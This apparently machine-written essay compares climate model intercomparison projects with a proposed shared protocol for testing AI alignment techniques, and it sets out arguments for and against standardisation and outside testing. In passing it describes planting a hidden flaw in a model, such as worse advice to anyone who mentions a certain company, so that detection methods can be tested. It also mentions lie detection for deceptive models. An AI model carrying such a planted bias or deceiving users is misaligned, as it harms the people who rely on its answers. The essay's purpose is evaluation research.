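# Comparing alignment techniques under a common protocol, on the model of climate intercomparison projects

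## How climate model intercomparison works, and its counterpart in alignment

In an intercomparison project, separate groups run their own models or techniques under one agreed protocol and submit their results in one format. The written protocol lists the inputs, the experiments, the choices each group may make for itself and the outputs it must submit. Climate scientists have organised such projects since the 1980s. The largest, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), supplies much of the evidence on future warming in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

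AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Its researchers have many competing techniques but nothing on the scale of CMIP for comparing them. A group with a new technique usually tests it on AI models it chooses, using its own measure of success. When two groups report different results, readers often cannot tell whether the difference comes from the techniques, the AI models or only the scoring. Climate modellers once had much the same problem, and they addressed it by running an ordinary controlled experiment across dozens of institutions. If every group starts from the same inputs and reports the same quantities, the remaining differences must come from whatever the groups did not share.

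### Climate models and the trouble with comparing them

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, often together with the oceans, land and ice. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) describes how the program uses physical laws to predict the weather a short step ahead for the entire globe, then repeats the step until it has covered decades or centuries. The averages and extremes of the simulated weather make up the model's climate.

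A climate model works on a grid, and clouds, rising warm air and turbulence are mostly too small for the grid to capture. Each group writes approximate formulas for them, and both the formulas and the grids vary from group to group. In the first large atmospheric intercomparison project, the models had anywhere from 2 to 30 vertical levels (Gates 1992, *AMIP*).

Two models with so little in common will disagree about, say, winter rainfall in the tropics. The disagreement is useful only to someone who can trace it to a cause, and before the late 1980s hardly anyone could. According to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a 2025 history of the field by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, groups generally did not release their output, so only a model's builders and their close collaborators analysed it. Weather forecasters had compared their models since the 1950s, but climate runs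 needed far more computing and, Gates adds, the field had no clear experimental strategy. Most comparisons used runs that groups had already made for their own purposes, under conditions each had chosen. Gates distinguishes these from comparisons in which every group makes a new run under common conditions, and regards the decision to adopt this approach as a major step forward, however simple it sounds.

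Two early exercises showed the benefits of such a step. In 1982 an international project began to compare the computer codes that climate models use for radiation, the flow of sunlight and heat through the air. Durack and colleagues report that the codes disagreed by 30 to 70 watts per square metre on heat radiation under clear skies, a very large gap for a calculation based on well-known physics. The finding prompted a campaign to collect observations that could resolve the disagreement.

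In the late 1980s, a project called FANGIO imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 versions of atmospheric models. Its participants concluded that clouds were the main reason the models differed in climate sensitivity, which is how much warming a given disturbance to the climate produces. The project addressed one narrow question, which took little more than global averages to answer.

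### The first atmospheric project

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) gave every modelling group the same observed monthly averages of sea surface temperature and sea ice, covering January 1979 to December 1988. Each group's model then simulated the atmosphere above that ocean. In nature the sea and the air heat and cool each other, so when a model simulates both, an error in one soon affects the other. In AMIP the simulated air could respond to the water but could not change it, so differences between models could not come from errors in simulating the ocean. *An Overview of the Results of the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP)* (Gates, Boyle and colleagues, 1998) dates the project's establishment to 1989; other accounts put its start in 1990.

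The organisers fixed only two other physical inputs: carbon dioxide at 345 parts per million and sunlight at 1,365 watts per square metre. They chose the decade as a compromise, since a longer period would have given steadier averages but good global observations are scarcer for earlier years. The decade also included the strong El Niño of 1982–83. An El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that shifts weather around the world, so it tests whether a model responds to the sea as the real atmosphere does.

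Each group represented soil, snow and vegetation in its own way and used its own map of surface heights. Each also chose its own weather for the first day, since the starting state would presumably stop mattering after a month. The output requirements were much stricter. Groups had to submit monthly averages of specified surface quantities such as pressure, air temperature, cloudiness and soil moisture. They also had to submit temperature, humidity and wind at three standard heights in the atmosphere, and a set of north-to-south cross-sections. The organisers also requested a record of the model's full state every six simulated hours, so that later analysts could study questions they couldn't answer from the monthly averages.

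More than 30 groups took part in AMIP. The Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison (PCMDI), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, stored the results and provided computer time to groups that needed it. Durack and colleagues note that AMIP gave many of these groups their first chance to run a model for longer than one simulated year.

Gates and colleagues found that the average of all the models resembled the observed map of sea-level pressure more closely than any single model did, though how much to read into such averages is contested. The spread, meaning the differences among results for the same experiment, is more instructive here. Models disagreed most about sea-level pressure near the poles. Gates and colleagues attributed much of this to differing surface heights and differing methods of converting pressure on high ground to its sea-level equivalent,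 which AMIP had left to the groups. Part of the scatter in cloud cover arose simply because groups defined "total cloudiness" differently. So some of the disagreement came from how groups defined and calculated their outputs, even though the project used a common ocean and a common output list.

### From one experiment to a standing project

AMIP could not simulate climate change because it took its ocean conditions from historical records. Coupled models, which join a simulated atmosphere to a simulated ocean, needed a separate project. Meehl, Boer and colleagues (2000), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, trace that project to a 1994 workshop in La Jolla, California, and date its launch to late 1995.

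The first phase collected simulations of an unchanging present-day climate from 21 models, nearly every coupled model that existed then. About half of them used artificial corrections to the heat, water or wind stress passing between air and sea, mainly to stop the simulated climate from drifting. The second phase, from 1997, added an experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year, and 17 of the models contributed. The organisers later went straight from phase three to phase five, to match the number of the IPCC's fifth report. The project is now in phase seven.

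Four pieces of machinery hold it together. One is a small set of entry experiments, which every group must run before it can take part in anything else. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, set out the current design. A revised draft of the paper by Dunne and colleagues lists the mandatory runs:

- a control run of at least 400 simulated years under the conditions of 1850, which shows how much a model drifts and fluctuates when nothing pushes it
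- a run in which carbon dioxide jumps at once to four times its pre-industrial level, from which analysts estimate the model's eventual warming
- a run in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year for 150 years
- a simulation of the actual climate from 1850 to 2021
- the AMIP experiment, now extended to 2021
- three 30-year atmosphere-only runs that measure how strongly greenhouse gases and other human influences disturb the model's energy balance

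Several of these experiments are physically unrealistic, such as the one in which carbon dioxide quadruples instantly. They are included because a large, simple change makes differences between models easy to see, and because groups typically run such experiments anyway while developing a model. Repeating them in each phase also lets analysts compare a model with its predecessors.

Beyond the entry set, participation is voluntary. Research communities propose specialised projects on topics such as clouds, ice sheets and past climates, and modelling groups choose which to run. According to Durack and colleagues, the organisers of the sixth phase approved a specialised project only if at least eight modelling groups had committed to running it.

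The second piece is common input data. A simulation of the climate since 1850 requires data on what influenced the climate in those years, and CMIP distributes datasets for each influence, including greenhouse gas concentrations, volcanic eruptions, sunlight, land use and smoke from fires. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) explains that results are easier to compare when groups use the same inputs. CMIP recommends the datasets but allows some flexibility in how groups apply them in their models.

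Durack and colleagues report that by 1997 the archives held tens of thousands of files from dozens of models, in various formats and with various names for the same quantity. From the third phase, the rules gave each requested variable one short name, such as "ts" for surface temperature and "pr" for precipitation. They also required each file to hold a single variable and to record which institution, model and experiment it came from. An analyst could now write a program once and run it on every model's output. The modelling groups had to rewrite their output in an unfamiliar form, and PCMDI wrote software to do most of the conversion for them. The naming convention behind the rules now covers about 4,900 physical quantities.

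The last component is the public archive. In the early phases, only researchers with a registered project could use the data. The third phase opened the results to anyone with an internet connection, and people outside the group that built a model now do most of the analysis of it. The archive is now a network of computers at centres across the world, according to CMIP's guidance for data users.

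According to Durack and colleagues, AMIP's first phase had one experiment and about a gigabyte of data, while the sixth phase of CMIP had 322 experiments and more than 16 million gigabytes. Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 modelling centres to take part in the seventh phase, and its results have begun to come in. A European ocean and climate modelling project devoted a November 2026 session to results from data already in the archive or on the way there (EERIE, *All things CMIP7*, 2026). CLIVAR, an international programme on climate variability, has scheduled a three-day meeting in January 2027 to analyse whatever simulations are available by then.

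### One protocol in full: AIMIP

CMIP is too large to describe in full, but a recent offshoot, the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), is small enough. AIMIP compares AI models of the climate, not alignment techniques, but it is closer to the alignment case than CMIP is because its participants are machine-learning systems. Its organisers had to deal with participants that can memorise the test, a danger in any comparison of trained systems.

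The models in AIMIP learn the behaviour of the atmosphere from data, whereas conventional models calculate it from physical equations. Some AIMIP models are hybrids that do both. They are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that blends observations with a forecasting model. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol and the first results. Six groups submitted eight models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), NVIDIA and the University of Maryland submitted one each, the University of Washington submitted one jointly with NVIDIA, and Google Research and a group called ArchesWeather submitted two each.

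The experiment copies AMIP. Every model receives the same monthly sea surface temperatures and sea ice and must simulate the atmosphere above them from October 1978 to December 2024. Groups could build their models however they liked, but could train the learned parts only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. The test period was 2015 to 2024. Anyone can download the data for those years, so keeping them out of training depended on the groups following the rule. The organisers also expected groups to document the training in detail and release each trained model publicly.

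The protocol bans carbon dioxide as an input, even though it drives the warming that the models should reproduce. Henn and colleagues explain that the gas rises steadily, so a model could use its concentration to identify the year. For example, a model could identify 1997 and reproduce a memorized link between that year and a major El Niño. It would then score well on the training years without having learned how the atmosphere works. Without carbon dioxide, the models can still pick up the warming trend indirectly, because sea temperatures in the input data also rise.

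Each group had to submit five runs, because weather is chaotic and two runs of the same model will differ by chance. An ensemble is a set of runs or models that analysts examine together. Here it gives a rough idea of how much of a difference between two models is due to chance. The groups could generate the five runs by any method. Ai2 started its model from slightly different initial weather, ArchesWeather changed the random seed in one of its two models, and NVIDIA combined different saved versions of its trained network. These methods do not all measure quite the same kind of variation, which the organisers accepted so that they could include very different designs.

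Groups had to submit temperature, humidity and wind at seven levels of the atmosphere, plus surface quantities such as air temperature and precipitation if their models predicted them. They supplied monthly averages for the whole period and daily averages for the first 15 months and the last 12, using CMIP's variable names so that existing climate software could read the data. A typical full submission was about 190 gigabytes.

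Finally, the organisers requested two sets of runs with the sea surface 2 and 4 degrees Celsius warmer everywhere. The training data include no such conditions, and there are no observations to check the results against. The results can only be compared with the expectation, from physics and conventional models, that the air warms about as much as the sea does, and the land somewhat more.

The AI models simulated past climate well. Most had smaller average errors against ERA5 than the one conventional model in the comparison, GFDL-CM4 from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. According to Henn, the best AI models had about half the error of GFDL-CM4 in quantities such as near-surface air temperature. The AI models also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño about as well as GFDL-CM4 or slightly better.

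The comparison somewhat favors the AI models, because they were trained on ERA5 and then evaluated against it, while nobody had tuned GFDL-CM4 to it. An unsigned referee report, *Reviewer Comments on "AIMIP Phase 1"*, argues that closeness to the training target does not by itself establish physical realism or skill at projection. The referee also objects that one run of one conventional model, with no data after 2014, cannot represent conventional models in general.

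The models differed in how well they reproduced warming trends. In the test decade, Google's and ArchesWeather's models and the University of Washington's DLESyM tracked the observed acceleration fairly well, while the models from Ai2, NVIDIA and Maryland fell short of it. Ai2's model probably fell short because the rules banned carbon dioxide as an input, since a similar version that received it had captured the trend in earlier work. The organisers wrote that rule to stop one kind of cheating, but it seems to have handicapped a participant that wasn't cheating. Someone who read only the scores would have blamed the model instead of the rule.

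The models' results differed when the seas were warmer. Google's higher-resolution model and DLESyM roughly reproduced GFDL-CM4's pattern, with extra warming over land. ArchesWeather's two models warmed but showed no extra warming over land. The models from Ai2, NVIDIA and Maryland warmed too little over the ocean and, implausibly, cooled over land.

How each group filled in sea surface temperatures over land, where none exist, does not explain the differences between the models well. Henn and colleagues considered this explanation because some groups left the filled values unchanged when the seas warmed. ArchesWeather, NVIDIA and Maryland all used constant filler values and got different patterns, while Ai2 and Google both merged the sea data with other land values and got results at opposite ends of the range. The referee wants Henn and colleagues to work out what change each model actually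 received. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the spread is a failure to generalise and how much comes from differences in how the groups prepared the inputs.

Two more of the referee's complaints matter to anyone borrowing the design. DLESyM was trained on data up to June 2016, which includes a year and a half of the ten-year test period. Henn and colleagues disclose this, but the referee wants the model marked in every affected figure. The larger complaint is that the eight models differ in architecture, training method, time step, resolution and purpose all at once. AIMIP can therefore compare complete systems under shared conditions, but it cannot show that a particular architecture is responsible for a particular result. That would require changing one component at a time.

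### The counterpart in alignment

An alignment technique is a procedure meant to make an AI model behave as intended, or to find out whether it does. Examples include training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers and questioning it in many disguised ways to see whether it lies. An interpretability method explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, the numbers that pass through the network as it produces an answer. A shared model is an AI model that all participants in a comparison apply their techniques to. A model organism is an AI model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw so that they can test techniques on it. The name comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies and mice to learn about other animals.

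Suppose the organisers train a model to give slightly worse advice to anyone who mentions a certain company. They send copies to ten groups and say only that something may be wrong. Each group applies its own technique and reports, in a common format, what it thinks the flaw is and how sure it is. The organisers know the flaw, so they can check the reports. The parts of this exercise correspond to those of a climate project as follows.

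| In a climate intercomparison | In an alignment intercomparison |
|---|---|
| The climate model that each group brings | The alignment technique or interpretability method that each group brings |
| Common inputs, such as observed sea temperatures | The shared AI model |
| Observations of the real climate | A known behaviour that the organisers planted |
| Required output variables | The target quantity: the precisely defined number that every participant reports |
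| Several runs per model | Several runs per technique, with different random seeds |
| Seas 2 and 4 degrees warmer | AI models or flaws unlike those on which the groups developed their techniques |

The word "model" has a different role on each side of the table, which regularly causes confusion. Climate intercomparisons test the models themselves, while the alignment version tests techniques by applying them to a shared AI model.

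Climate models all represent one Earth, but alignment techniques have no such common target. However much their code differs, all climate models produce a temperature for Paris in July 2010, which researchers can check against a thermometer reading taken there. Alignment techniques serve different purposes. One makes a model refuse dangerous requests, another detects whether it is lying, and a third describes how it does arithmetic. These three produce no common quantity, and a low score for the lie detector on a refusal test would mean nothing. A protocol for alignment would have to start by choosing a task that a reasonable number of techniques attempt, and leave out the rest. AIMIP had a milder form of this problem, even though its models all represent the Earth. The referee found that the paper never quite defines which capability all eight models are supposed to share.

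There are two smaller mismatches that the table doesn't show. First, a climate model doesn't change the sea temperatures it is given, but many alignment techniques alter the AI model they work on, so the groups may soon be studying different models. Second, climate models can be checked against observations of the real climate, whereas the organisers of an alignment comparison invent the behaviours they plant, and a technique that finds planted flaws may not find those that arise by accident. The climate runs with warmer seas may be the closest counterpart to the problem that worries alignment researchers most, which is how a technique will perform on future AI systems that nobody can test yet. Even there, climate scientists are better off, because they know from physics roughly what a plausible answer looks like.

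### What an intercomparison is not

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can run a system on it at any time, and the result is usually a single score and a rank. Henn contrasts AIMIP with WeatherBench, a leaderboard for AI weather forecasts, where the measures of success are fairly obvious. They are less obvious for climate. An intercomparison collects outputs in bulk, which other researchers can then examine for purposes the organisers did not foresee. Henn and colleagues report errors on many separate quantities and do not name an overall winner. The distinction between benchmarks and intercomparisons is not sharp. Henn also calls AIMIP a shared benchmark experiment, and by 1998 AMIP had become a standard performance test for atmospheric models.

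In a cross-evaluation, each company applies its own tests to another company's models. This outside scrutiny is useful. But if company A's tests find more faults in company B's model than B's tests find in A's, B's model could be worse or A's tests could be harsher. The harness (the software, tools, prompts and settings used to run the model) often differs too. To separate these causes, the companies would have to run a small intercomparison, applying both sets of tests to both models under the same settings.

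In an outside audit, an independent party gets access to one developer's AI systems or safety procedures and judges whether they meet some standard or bear out the company's claims. The auditor can use whatever methods seem best for the case, but has to pick some technique to search for hidden flaws. A joint comparison of these techniques on models with planted flaws could show how often each technique finds them.

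## Three views on comparing alignment techniques under one protocol

Researchers who agree that results on alignment techniques are hard to compare have drawn three conclusions. Some want research groups to adopt a common protocol now. Others think the field understands its subject too poorly to know what a protocol should measure, and would rather have many approaches than comparable ones. A third camp cares mostly that people outside the competing groups do the measuring.

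The camps overlap. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, has called for a technical standard and has also signed a letter demanding independent evaluators. Much of the published argument is about testing AI models, whose makers want to show that the models are capable or safe, and it applies only partly to testing alignment techniques.

### Agree on a protocol now

One argument for a common protocol is that there are many techniques to compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) is a survey of more than 180 pages on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. For the single task of splitting a network's activity into parts that mean something to a person, it covers sparse autoencoders and several variants of them, transcoders, crosscoders, and older statistical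 tools such as principal component analysis. Sparse autoencoders are small extra networks that re-express the activity as a few active "features" from a long list. Anyone choosing among these methods needs results from the same network, scored in the same way. The survey has a section on the need for standardised evaluation and proposes five dimensions for judging claims about a network's mechanisms.

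A second complaint is that researchers cannot check the field's progress. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a July meeting of nearly 200 people, reports this complaint from several speakers. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, asked for measurements that would show whether safety work is keeping pace with capabilities, since researchers currently have almost no way to tell. Gleave said that there are no standard benchmarks for reliability, and that serious failures are rare, so even a year of testing reveals little. He pointed out that developers can look up how well a model writes code but not how often it will wipe a company's live database. He wants a technical standard that would give more than 99 per cent confidence in the safety of any system that met it.

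These complaints lead naturally to the idea of a common protocol. Suppose one group reports that its training method halves the rate at which a model deceives users, and another, using a different model and definition of deception, reports a reduction of a third. Even if both groups were careful, their figures would be comparable only if they had agreed on a protocol.

Bokulich and Bocchi's *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* describes a similar problem in the physics of the 1920s, when inconsistent values for fundamental constants undermined comparisons between laboratories and between countries. Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley, searched the literature for measurements of each constant and often reprocessed the raw data himself. For the speed of light, Albert Michelson's rotating mirror had given 299,796 kilometres per second, and an electrical method used by Edward Rosa and Noah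 Dorsey had given 299,710. Birge's corrections raised the electrical figure to 299,790, which cut the gap from 86 kilometres per second to 6. A third method still came out nearly 100 lower than Michelson's. Uniform treatment thus showed that a large part of one disagreement came from how people had processed their data. But every physicist whose data Birge used meant the same thing by "the speed of light", an advantage that alignment researchers lack.

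Birge's work also made him few friends, according to Bokulich and Bocchi. This bears on the third argument for moving now, which is that standards are easier to adopt while a field is small and its members have less to give up. Climate modellers settled on a common file format late and had to rewrite their output. An alignment group with years of published scores on its own measure would lose the comparison with its earlier work if it switched, so it would have a motive to defend that measure. This argument supports haste only up to a point, because the climate modellers did eventually convert. Waiting makes a standard harder to adopt, but there is no sign that it makes adoption impossible.

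The best-known call for an institution to do this work, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations* (2023), is older than most of the techniques in question. It identifies three coordination problems in how developers and outside groups test whether AI systems are dangerous: too few kinds of evaluator, badly allocated effort and races to the bottom. Such a race could start if developers are allowed to choose their evaluator, because the lenient ones would then get the work. The paper proposes an international consortium of AI developers and third-party evaluators, modelled partly on bodies that do similar jobs in other fields.

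All three problems have counterparts in the testing of alignment techniques. The people who invent a technique usually run its main test. Researchers publish many studies of popular methods but none of obscure ones, and a group that can choose among benchmarks may choose one that favors its own results. A consortium could assign the neglected comparisons and stop members from picking favorable benchmarks. If it included developers, it would also have the people whose models and computers a large comparison needs. Advocates of outside testing would object most to the developers' membership.

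Advocates of a protocol also think there is enough to measure under one. At the Seoul meeting, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton observed that aviation, nuclear and automotive engineers never certify a system on a single accuracy figure. He proposed four dimensions for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own: consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. This list may be wrong, but a protocol can be useful before anyone has the right one. The first atmospheric project exposed the conflicting definitions of "total cloudiness" only because its organisers had asked for the figure.

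### Too early to standardise

"The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science", a 1961 essay by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, is the best source of arguments against an early protocol, although he wrote it about physics and chemistry. The essay quotes a line from the physicist Lord Kelvin that appears on the front of the social science building at the University of Chicago: "If you cannot measure, your knowledge is meager and unsatisfactory." Fjelland repeats the quotation, citing Kuhn, in *Some Philosophical Aspects of Measurement*.

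Kuhn thought that theory usually comes before measurement, and that people who admire measurement often reverse the order. In a passage reproduced in *Theory precedes measurement* (Andrich, 1998), he writes that scientists often can't get numbers that fit a theory until they know which numbers to look for. They can use a law to work out what to measure, but they can rarely discover the law by starting from measurements.

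His example comes from chemistry. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor 2016) explains that before John Dalton's atomic theory, chemists had complex and inconsistent data on the weights in which substances combine. Dalton's theory implied that atoms join in simple whole-number ratios. Chemists then knew roughly what they ought to find, and could adjust their instruments and techniques until they found it. "Before Dalton's theory was announced, measurements did not give the same results," Kuhn wrote. If someone had organised an intercomparison of chemists in 1795, a few years before Dalton, they could have sent everyone the same vessels and forms, but they would have collected a spread of results that nobody knew how to interpret, and might well have blamed the chemists.

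Kuhn also asked what it means for two numbers to agree. Textbooks print tables of predictions beside measurements, and one of his examples puts 1.414 next to 1.418. Readers learn from the table's presence in an accepted textbook, not from the figures themselves, that the profession regards such a gap as "reasonable agreement". As Bokulich and Bocchi note, the standard varies widely between fields. Spectroscopists expected the first six or eight digits to match, while astronomers working on the theory of stellar magnitudes could be satisfied with agreement within a factor of ten.

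Alignment researchers have no such standard. If two lie detectors agree on 80 per cent of a model's conversations, nobody can say whether that is good. A protocol would still produce tables of these figures. On Kuhn's account, newcomers would learn from the tables what counts as good, and choices the first organisers made for convenience would become the profession's standard. This worry is more specific than the general one about measuring the wrong thing, because the protocol would do harm even if every number it produced were correct.

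Some alignment researchers call their field "preparadigmatic", a term from Kuhn's later work. They mean that it has no shared achievement, like Newton's mechanics, to settle which problems are worth solving and by what methods. The survey by Barez and colleagues gives this description some support by dividing mechanistic interpretability into six orientations with different goals. Some researchers look for safety interventions that work on substitute tasks, while others want a complete account of the mechanism, study how abilities form during training, trace the causes of a model's behaviour over time, get models to interpret themselves, or automate the research. A contest to improve behaviour on a substitute task would suit the first group but be nearly irrelevant to anyone studying how abilities form. Barez and colleagues add that the field's scope and standards are still evolving. They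 also propose a unified evaluation framework, so they evidently do not think that the variety rules one out.

The workshop in Seoul gave an example of the harm early agreement might have done. Researchers treat a network's momentary activity, a long list of numbers, as a point in a space with many dimensions. Much interpretability work assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction in that space, so a point further along the "deception" direction means more deception. Atticus Geiger of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that this assumption is false and that models store concepts in curved, multidimensional shapes. He added that labeling a direction "deception" is no evidence that the direction has any effect in the model.

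If interpretability groups had written a protocol a few years earlier, they might well have required every group to submit one direction per concept, and a group whose method found a curve couldn't have reported it. This is a strong objection to any protocol that prescribes the form of an explanation, but a much weaker one to a protocol that tests what the explanation is useful for, such as predicting what the model will do next or finding a planted flaw. The atmospheric project likewise specified the outputs and let the groups choose their methods.

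Even a sensible measure can mislead people who rely on it. In *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers judge AI weather models almost entirely by how closely their forecasts match a reference dataset. They credit this shared measure with rapid progress, but a model can forecast well and still have the physics wrong. Aurora, a Microsoft model, forecasts individual pollutants well up to five days ahead but doesn't preserve the chemical relationship between nitrogen oxides and ozone. A model like that could fail when emissions change. Kelp and colleagues still recommend a shared reporting standard, but want it built around physical tests.

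The other half of the "too early" case is that a common protocol could reduce the diversity of approaches. Nobody knows which techniques will work on AI systems more capable than today's, so the field's best protection may be a wide range of approaches that would not all fail for the same reason. A ranking tends to draw students and funders towards the approaches at the top, even when the order reflects only performance on current models. The approach that eventually works might be one that looked poor early on. The common experiments would also take time that groups would otherwise spend on their own ideas.

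Defenders of variety can cite Fjelland's example of the decathlon. Athletes receive a total score for ten events, but no physical property corresponds to being good at the decathlon. Fjelland calls treating the total as a measure of something real the error of reification. An "alignment score" that averaged refusals, honesty and resistance to manipulation would invite that error, and its ranking of techniques would depend on the weights the organisers chose. An intercomparison can report its quantities separately, as the climate projects do, but readers could still add them up.

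How immature the field is remains a matter of judgement. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". By March 2026, FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) was describing the organisation's own London meeting as the work of a field moving from exploratory research to concrete, tractable problems, including auditable safety standards. FAR.AI is not neutral, since its head is campaigning for standards. The two descriptions could also both be true. A field can have some tractable problems while its central concepts are still in dispute, and a protocol needs only the tractable problems.

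### Thermometers before a theory of heat

Unlike Kuhn's chemists, the people who made thermometers didn't have to wait for a theory. The philosopher Hasok Chang's history of their work, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is useful to both sides.

Granados Mateo retells the main episodes in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. In 1776 the Royal Society in London set up a committee to standardize thermometry, because even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Everyone knew that air pressure affected the boiling point, but other things seemed to affect it too, including how violently the water boiled. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2 degrees Celsius at normal pressure before boiling explosively.

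The boiling point of water therefore could not serve as a standard until someone had specified the conditions, even though it had seemed to be fixed by nature. Experimenters eventually got a reliable reference by using the steam above the water, in suitable vessels at a stated pressure. Chang concludes that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured". A model organism, in which researchers plant a flaw, is much the same kind of manufactured fixed point.

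Fixed points were not enough to make thermometers agree at other temperatures. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, includes his table of readings from thermometers filled with three different liquids. All three agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, where their makers had calibrated them.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
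| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When a mercury thermometer reads 25, a water thermometer reads 5. Choosing between them requires knowing which liquid expands evenly as it warms, and finding that out requires a thermometer that is already accurate. Alignment researchers face a similar problem. To know which lie detector to trust, they would need to know when a model is lying, which is what they wanted the detector for. Two detectors might both pass a test on planted lies and still disagree on all other cases.

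In the nineteenth century, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault partly avoided the problem by testing thermometers for consistency instead of looking for the true scale. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he changed details that shouldn't matter. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5 degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. This gave Regnault a good reason to prefer air thermometers without relying on a theory of heat, though it didn't prove that they gave the true temperature.

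Alignment groups could run Regnault's test now. They would apply one technique to one AI model several times, changing only the random seed or the wording of the prompts, and measure how much the answers changed. Barez and colleagues list features that change from seed to seed among the failings of sparse autoencoders. The test can expose a bad technique but can't show that a technique is good, since a lie detector that labeled every conversation honest would be perfectly consistent.

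Chang calls the general process epistemic iteration. People start with a standard they suspect is flawed and use it to find the flaws. The NYU notes give an example from Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids but knew that the mixing vessel's own temperature would distort it. His solution was to start with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids and measure the mixture. He could then bring the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat the experiment, with a smaller error each time.

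This history supports adopting a protocol now, but less strongly than it first seems to. Thermometers had existed for well over a century by 1776, so the committee was standardising a craft that already had a great deal of practical knowledge behind it. Regnault could prefer air thermometers to mercury ones only because both existed. If an earlier authority had made everyone use mercury, he would have had nothing to compare it with. Chang calls his position "pluralistic traditionalism", meaning that inquiry has to start within some tradition, but one tradition can produce many competing lines of work. For alignment, that would mean an imperfect protocol that groups expect to revise and are free to work outside.

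Alignment may not resemble temperature at all. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* contrasts temperature with quality of life, which health researchers also try to measure. Iteration eventually led to a theory of heat and definite values for temperature. The meaning of quality of life does not settle in that way, because people in new circumstances can always ask new questions about it. "Behaving as people intend" seems a lot like quality of life, while "found the flaw that the organisers planted" seems more like temperature. A protocol could avoid the objection by measuring only quantities of the second kind, but it would leave out much of what people mean by alignment.

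### Let outsiders do the comparing

Advocates of outside testing think that who runs the tests matters more than when groups agree on a protocol, because competitors who run the tests themselves will be grading their own work. They can cite many examples from ordinary capability benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software tasks that AI companies used for years to advertise their models' coding ability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran 489 of the tasks and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. It averaged results over 5 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, and 5 for Opus 4.7. Starting with its o3-mini model, OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks. Many readers compare these scores as though they measured the same thing.

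All of this can happen without dishonesty. The weeks before a launch are hectic, and if three attempts out of ten fail for technical reasons, a company may well report five. But the company already has an interest in the result when it makes these decisions. Inventors of alignment techniques are in the same position. A group with a new lie detector chooses the model, the lies and the threshold. It has probably spent months tuning its own method and much less time tuning the older one it compares against. That difference in tuning alone can make its detector score higher.

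The remedy has precedents in other industries. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Manufacturers at first attacked the tests and claimed they were so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has changed its tests repeatedly and marks ratings from different periods as not comparable, which suggests that a standard need not stop a field from developing.

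The accounting precedent took longer to develop. The Great Depression exposed how misleading companies' own accounts could be, and the United States eventually adopted common accounting rules (generally accepted accounting principles). After another round of scandals, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee auditors. Enron, the most notorious company in that round, had an outside auditor, but an auditor that the company chooses and pays may not be very independent.

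Both precedents combine independence with a common method. Euro NCAP puts competing cars through the same crashes, and auditors check accounts against the same rules. Outsiders who each tested AI models in their own way would be more trustworthy than the companies, but their results would be no easier to compare. Car testers also knew they wanted to prevent injury to the people inside. Outside testing therefore needs a common protocol to work as its advocates intend, and any such protocol is open to Kuhn's objection.

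For AI models, one workable arrangement might be for a company to give an outside organisation access to a nearly final model at least a week before release. The testers would run standard benchmarks under standard conditions and commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the company objected that its model works best with particular tools, they would also test it with those tools and report both figures. The testing organisations would be non-profits funded by companies, governments and donors. They would not depend on any single funder, and companies would hold no board seats. If one firm submitted its model, its rivals' refusals would be more noticeable, and large customers could insist on outside tests before signing contracts. Until such organisations exist, the companies could agree on common methods for public benchmarks and sign a joint report, which would be a small version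 of the protocol that people in the first camp want.

Reporting both figures would also help with the main weakness of outside tests, which is that outsiders may use an unfamiliar technique badly, and its inventors will then blame them for a poor result. If both groups run the technique on the same model, the gap between their results shows how much the technique depends on who uses it.

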